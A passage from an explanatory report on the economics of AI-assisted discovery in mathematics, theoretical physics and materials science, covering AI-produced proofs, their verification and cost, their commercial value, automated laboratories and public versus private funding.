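Mithril's founder used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories and got promising results in mice in under 18 months, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic reports early progress in using Claude to accelerate drug development*. Anthropic says a first candidate could enter human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. If trials and review take the usual time, it would reach the market around 2036, although trials for rare diseases are sometimes shorter. About half of Anthropic's compute commitments fall due before the end of 2030,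 so revenue from other customers will have to cover that half.

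## Physics, mathematics and materials

AI has done much more for mathematics than for medicine, largely because a mathematician with the right software can find out in a day whether an idea is right, while a drug company may wait ten years. In physics and materials science, the wait depends on whether somebody has to build something to test the idea.

| Result | How researchers checked it | Time taken |
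|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Proof-checking software | One day |
| A battery material chosen with AI | Making it and building a prototype | Up to nine months |
| The Higgs boson, a particle | A giant collider | 48 years |
| Gravitational waves, ripples in space | Detectors kilometres long | 99 years |

The last three times come from Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*. Those for physics run from the prediction to the detection.

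### Proofs that software can check

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points, the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous mathematical problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from a simple prediction.

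The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each logical step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year.

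On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about the limits of calculation. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two formulas for a square grid of numbers. If a two-by-two grid has rows a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, each formula has over six billion terms. Computers have a shortcut for the determinant, and the proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable one.

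OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to solve ten problems at roughly $2,000. Each problem's main question had gone at least a decade without progress. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the $2,000 leaves out the cost of any problems the model failed to solve.

A larger release on October 6 allows a rough cost estimate that includes failures. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, of which it counted 63%, or about 234, as fully solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 problems together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. At $100 an hour, $17,000 would pay for about a month of an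 expert's time.

Cheap checking makes a 6% success rate acceptable. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 and produces a plausible proof that an expert must spend 40 hours reading, at a cost of $4,000. The reading raises the cost of a full solution from $17,000 to $85,000. Software can do much of it for almost nothing, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within days, all from the group without Lean proofs.

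The most famous problems cost far more to attempt. OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Alpöge has not disclosed how much the Riemann proof used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues, reasonably, that access to that much computing now sets the limit on what one person can prove with AI.

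More capable models have therefore kept producing more mathematical results, with no sign yet of a limit. The developers used internal models for the biggest results, so it seems a cheaper model would have had little chance of solving those problems, no matter how many attempts it made.

### Who would buy a theorem?

Proving the Riemann hypothesis probably has almost no commercial value. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so anyone who could profit from it could already act on it. One use is testing whether a large number is prime, which encryption software does constantly. The generalised hypothesis, which Alpöge also proved, removes the element of chance from a standard test. But 40 rounds of the ordinary version already reduce the chance of wrongly accepting a number as prime to less than one in 10^24, so banks would have no reason to pay for an improvement.

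A large gain in knowledge can have almost no market value. In October OpenAI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, the limit would fall from 10^21 to 10^12, making it a billion times smaller. Leech and colleagues rated the practical value of the October result as "none".

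In a May email quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics, and that AI companies were putting some of their best people to work there. That is true of selling theorems, but other customers may pay more for the same ability. For example, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptography, which banks would want to know about before criminals do. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports no evidence that AI has come close to breaking the encryption in everyday use.

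### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform looks like a better commercial prospect because so many devices depend on it. It separates a signal into its frequencies, as a musician might pick out the notes in a chord. Mobile phones, medical scanners and radar all use it. For about 60 years the best method needed about n · log(n) steps for a signal of n numbers. OpenAI's models beat that twice in 2026:

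- In October, with about n · (log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, "give or take some 9's", as Aaronson (2026) puts it in *The Mathocalypse*.
- In November, with about n · √(log n) steps, along with a proof that no method of the same general kind can do better.

For a signal of a million numbers, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about 20. The October method would save about three steps in every ten trillion, so a calculation that takes a year would finish about ten microseconds sooner. The November method replaces 20 with √20, or about 4.5, which would make the calculation about 4.5 times as fast if nothing else changed.

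But formulas like these leave out a constant. Suppose the new method has K times as much overhead as the old one. It is then faster only if √(log₂ n) is greater than K, which means

n > 2^(K²)

With K at 4, the new method takes less arithmetic on signals of more than about 66,000 numbers. With K at 6, the signal must have more than 69 billion numbers, and with K at 10, more than 10^30, which no computer could store. The formula counts only arithmetic, but a real chip also spends much of its time moving data. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that the practical gain will depend on how well programmers can implement the method on hardware.

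In a discouraging precedent, two mathematicians found a way in 2019 to multiply whole numbers in n · log(n) steps, but it beats older methods only for extremely large numbers, according to Communications of the ACM. Engineers at Peking University built hardware that raised the speed of Fourier transforms from about 130 billion to 500 billion operations a second (Xinhua's *Chinese researchers create novel computing architecture for major power boost* (2026)). This nearly fourfold gain is close to what the November theorem would give on a million numbers with no overhead.

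Savings in matrix multiplication, the main operation in running AI models, could be worth much more. OpenAI proved that the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices can grow as slowly as about n^2.25, compared with n³ for the textbook method. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* explains that this will not make ChatGPT any faster for now. But by Amodei's figures, the industry's computing costs at least $100 billion a year, so a usable method that cut this by even 1% would save at least $1 billion a year.

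### Value that arrives decades later

Aaronson, a computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He expects that if mathematicians absorbed the ideas in all 372 sets of papers, they would use those ideas to do new things, some of practical value.

History gives him some support. Bernhard Riemann worked out a geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Albert Einstein built general relativity on it about 60 years later. Satellite navigation now relies on corrections from that theory. Suppose a theorem proved today eventually leads to benefits of $100 billion a year, starting in 60 years. At an interest rate of 5%, those benefits are worth $2 trillion when they begin and

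$2 trillion / 1.05^60 ≈ $107 billion

today. Even if only one theorem in 10,000 pays off like this, the average theorem is worth about $11 million, hundreds of times the upper estimate of what a full solution cost in October. If AI shortened the delay from 60 years to ten, the same benefits would be worth $1.2 trillion today. Both the size of the benefit and the odds are guesses, but the case for delayed value doesn't need them to be generous.

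Somebody, or some AI, does need to understand the proofs. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow, filled 166 dense pages. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the Riemann proof either.

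Unread proofs may hold results that nobody has noticed. Two outside researchers reading OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication found what appears to be the solution to another problem, open since the early 1970s, about how much circuitry it takes to spot a repeated item in a list. OpenAI hadn't presented it as a discovery, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Progress in mathematics may already be limited by how much attention people can give to proofs rather than by the supply of proofs.

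### Working out what known laws imply

AI's results in theoretical physics have so far come from the most mathematical parts of the subject. In February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 derived and proved a formula about gluons, the particles that hold a proton together. Physicists calculate a number called an amplitude for each way particles can scatter off one another, and its size determines how likely that outcome is. They had long assumed the amplitude was zero for one arrangement of spins. GPT-5.2 showed that it isn't zero when the particles' directions line up in a particular way. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a leading theorist who had been curious about the problem for 15 years, called the formulas "strikingly simple".

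OpenAI later solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. One of the October papers answered a question that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2007. It showed that a quantum computer could carry out any operation if it had the right table of answers to consult, which most experts had not expected. Aaronson says the result could bear on how hard it is to decode the radiation from a black hole, if somebody finds an efficient way to build the table.

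In each case the model worked out what accepted equations imply. Such work can be very valuable because engineers design chips, lasers and aircraft using laws that physicists have known for decades. Buckmaster thinks a deeper understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations could lead to better models of turbulence and lift. A new law about particles at very high energies might matter more to physicists but less to everyone else.

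### Finding new laws

To choose between two possible laws, a physicist needs evidence that favours one of them. For rival theories A and B,

odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if A is true / chance of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict every past experiment equally well, the last term is 1 and the odds don't change, no matter how clever the physicist is. String theory, an attempt to describe all particles and forces together, is an extreme case. According to Dubach, it has roughly 10^500 possible solutions. If all were equally likely, finding the right one would take about 1,660 perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiments.

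A smarter theorist could still help by showing that a theory contradicts itself, or by finding a prediction testable with existing data. If nature has regularities too complex for people to state, as Noah Smith suspects, AI might find some of them in measurements physicists already have. But Amodei counts particle physics among the fields short of data, and he wrote that even superintelligence might not help it drastically.

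Dubach also describes the worry that AI only matches patterns, while physics advances through new concepts. The Riemann proof makes this harder to believe. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October result on the hypothesis but found Alpöge and Claude's argument completely different at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. AI in fundamental physics now looks more limited by a lack of data than by a lack of ideas.

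### Los Alamos and the cost of everything else

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) uses the Manhattan Project to argue that intelligence is rarely the main constraint. The project gathered some of the best physicists alive at Los Alamos to design an atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

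Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks intelligence is most powerful where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. People apply it there first, so the remaining problems are ones where it is less valuable. He points to theoretical physics, which slowed down after the quantum revolution despite better instruments. In 1975 the physicist Paul Dirac recalled that second-rate physicists had once easily done first-rate work, whereas first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. Mukunda concludes that Altman's steep curve holds in mathematics but perhaps not far beyond it.

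His examples support the idea that thinking needs other inputs, but a small share of the budget doesn't mean a small share of the value. Los Alamos cost about $80 million, while a plan that made the rest of the project 5% cheaper would have saved about $96 million. One such plan was the gas centrifuge, which the wartime engineers abandoned because they couldn't make it work. Later versions enriched uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the wartime diffusion method needed.

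Mukunda says the Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley because they tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and understood that a pilot must constantly correct an unstable machine. Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful. The feedback from testing and the idea about control were both essential, and together they made up for the Wrights' much smaller budget.

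AI can also improve how scientists design and run expensive equipment. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. Google DeepMind trained an AI system to control the magnets of a Swiss tokamak, and it held the gas in shapes that no human operator had managed. Researchers at Princeton used AI to predict one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to adjust the machine and prevent it. At the Max Planck Institute, Mario Krenn's group used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors that should outperform human designs. A detector that can pick up signals from twice as far away covers eight times the volume of space, so it can detect about eight times as many events.

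Better control is worth more on more expensive instruments. If a fusion experiment costs $100 million a year and better control prevents a tenth of its runs from failing, it is worth about $10 million a year. These cases are evidence against the claim that intelligence is worth little once experiments become expensive, but they are weaker evidence for the value of frontier models, because the fusion systems were specialised programs trained for one job. Someone also has to build Krenn's detectors before astronomers can observe more events.

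### From a list of materials to a factory

New materials have to get through three stages. A computer first predicts which combinations of atoms should be stable and have useful properties. Chemists then find a recipe that makes the substance without too many impurities, and test whether it performs as predicted. Finally, a manufacturer needs to make it by the tonne at a competitive price, from ingredients it can buy.

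Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32.6 million candidate materials in about 80 hours and narrowed them to 18. Within nine months they had taken one as far as a working prototype of a battery that used 70% less lithium. Screening took about 1% of that time, so making it instantaneous would have saved little more than three days.

As in drug discovery, a better model helps more by picking better candidates than by picking them faster. Suppose chemists can make a third of the finalists, a tenth of those perform well enough, and a manufacturer can produce a fifth of those at a reasonable price. One finalist in 150 then goes into production, and a list of 18 has an 11% chance of including at least one success. If a better model doubled the share that perform well, the chance would rise to 21%.

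Chemists have disputed whether the longest lists of predicted materials contain much of value. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, 381,000 of them predicted to be stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists in California, reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Many entries were slight variations on known substances, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for ordinary use.

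A similar dispute arose over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that reported making 41 predicted materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined its X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In many crystals, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random, and a program that treats every crystal as ordered can misidentify these as new compounds. A-Lab's researchers defended the project by saying it showed that a laboratory could plan and run its own experiments.

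The critics were probably right about novelty, which matters to anyone who judges a list of materials by its length. But the robots did make most of the substances their operators thought they had made, or something close to them, so the objection doesn't count against the robots. The weak step was checking the results, and a more capable AI could well do that better.

### What automated laboratories change

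A-Lab made about 2.4 materials a day. At that rate, making everything GNoME predicted to be stable would take about 430 years. Researchers with a fast automated laboratory therefore still have to choose which materials to make, so a model that puts the best candidates near the top of the list remains valuable.

Robots shorten the wait between experiments. They can work at night, run many samples at once and record failures, which chemists seldom publish and which could help train better models. Using robots would give materials science more of the fast feedback that Mukunda considers essential. In the four-stage model of research discussed earlier, robots increase the number of tests each scientist can run.

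But some tests can't be run any faster. If a battery must survive 1,000 cycles of charging and discharging, and each cycle takes four hours, the test lasts 167 days. Testing a thousand batteries at once doesn't shorten it. If AI could reliably predict a battery's life from its first 100 cycles, the test would take 17 days. Automated laboratories and smarter models are complements here, because the laboratories can supply the data needed for such predictions.

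### Paying for discoveries that no firm can own

A battery maker can patent and sell a new material, but nobody can patent a theorem or a law of nature, so a company that pays to discover one gets little of the benefit. AI developers currently fund most of the new mathematics done by AI.

AI companies have reasons to work on hard mathematical problems besides selling theorems. Solving them shows how good a model is, and Hindustan Times describes the results as an unusual form of marketing. OpenAI says it began using its best model on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved one. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in the same week that Anthropic's shares began trading. If the proof raised investors' valuation of the company by 0.01%, its shareholders gained about $150 million.

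Prizes matter much less. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, less than OpenAI spent on its attempt. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes. The institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize, because it wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era", its president said in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026). The institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The prize could still attract a university team if the cost of such proofs falls as fast as other AI costs have.

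Developers also support scientists directly. OpenAI is giving 100,000 of them free access to its best ChatGPT models. At $200 a month each, the price of a top subscription, that access would be worth $240 million a year. The company has also promised to pay for conferences on its October results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

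This support could be fragile, because famous problems attract more publicity and fewer of them remain unsolved each month. The publicity has also begun to backfire. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in a letter that AI companies were closing off lines of research without adding to understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it.

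Governments spend far less on AI for science than companies spend on AI in general. In the United States the ratio is about 38 to 1 on a yearly basis. Dubach's figure of 75 to 1 compares two years of spending by large technology companies, over $250 billion, with one year of federal spending on AI research, $3.3 billion. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. That would pay for 80 exercises the size of OpenAI's October release, even at the upper estimate of $4 million each, so running costs alone needn't keep public research out of mathematics.

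Fundamental physics is much harder to pay for in this way. A government can buy a great deal of AI reasoning for a few million dollars, but the next large collider will cost billions and take decades to plan and build. An AI developer might analyse the collider's data for the publicity, but none could expect to recover the cost of building it.
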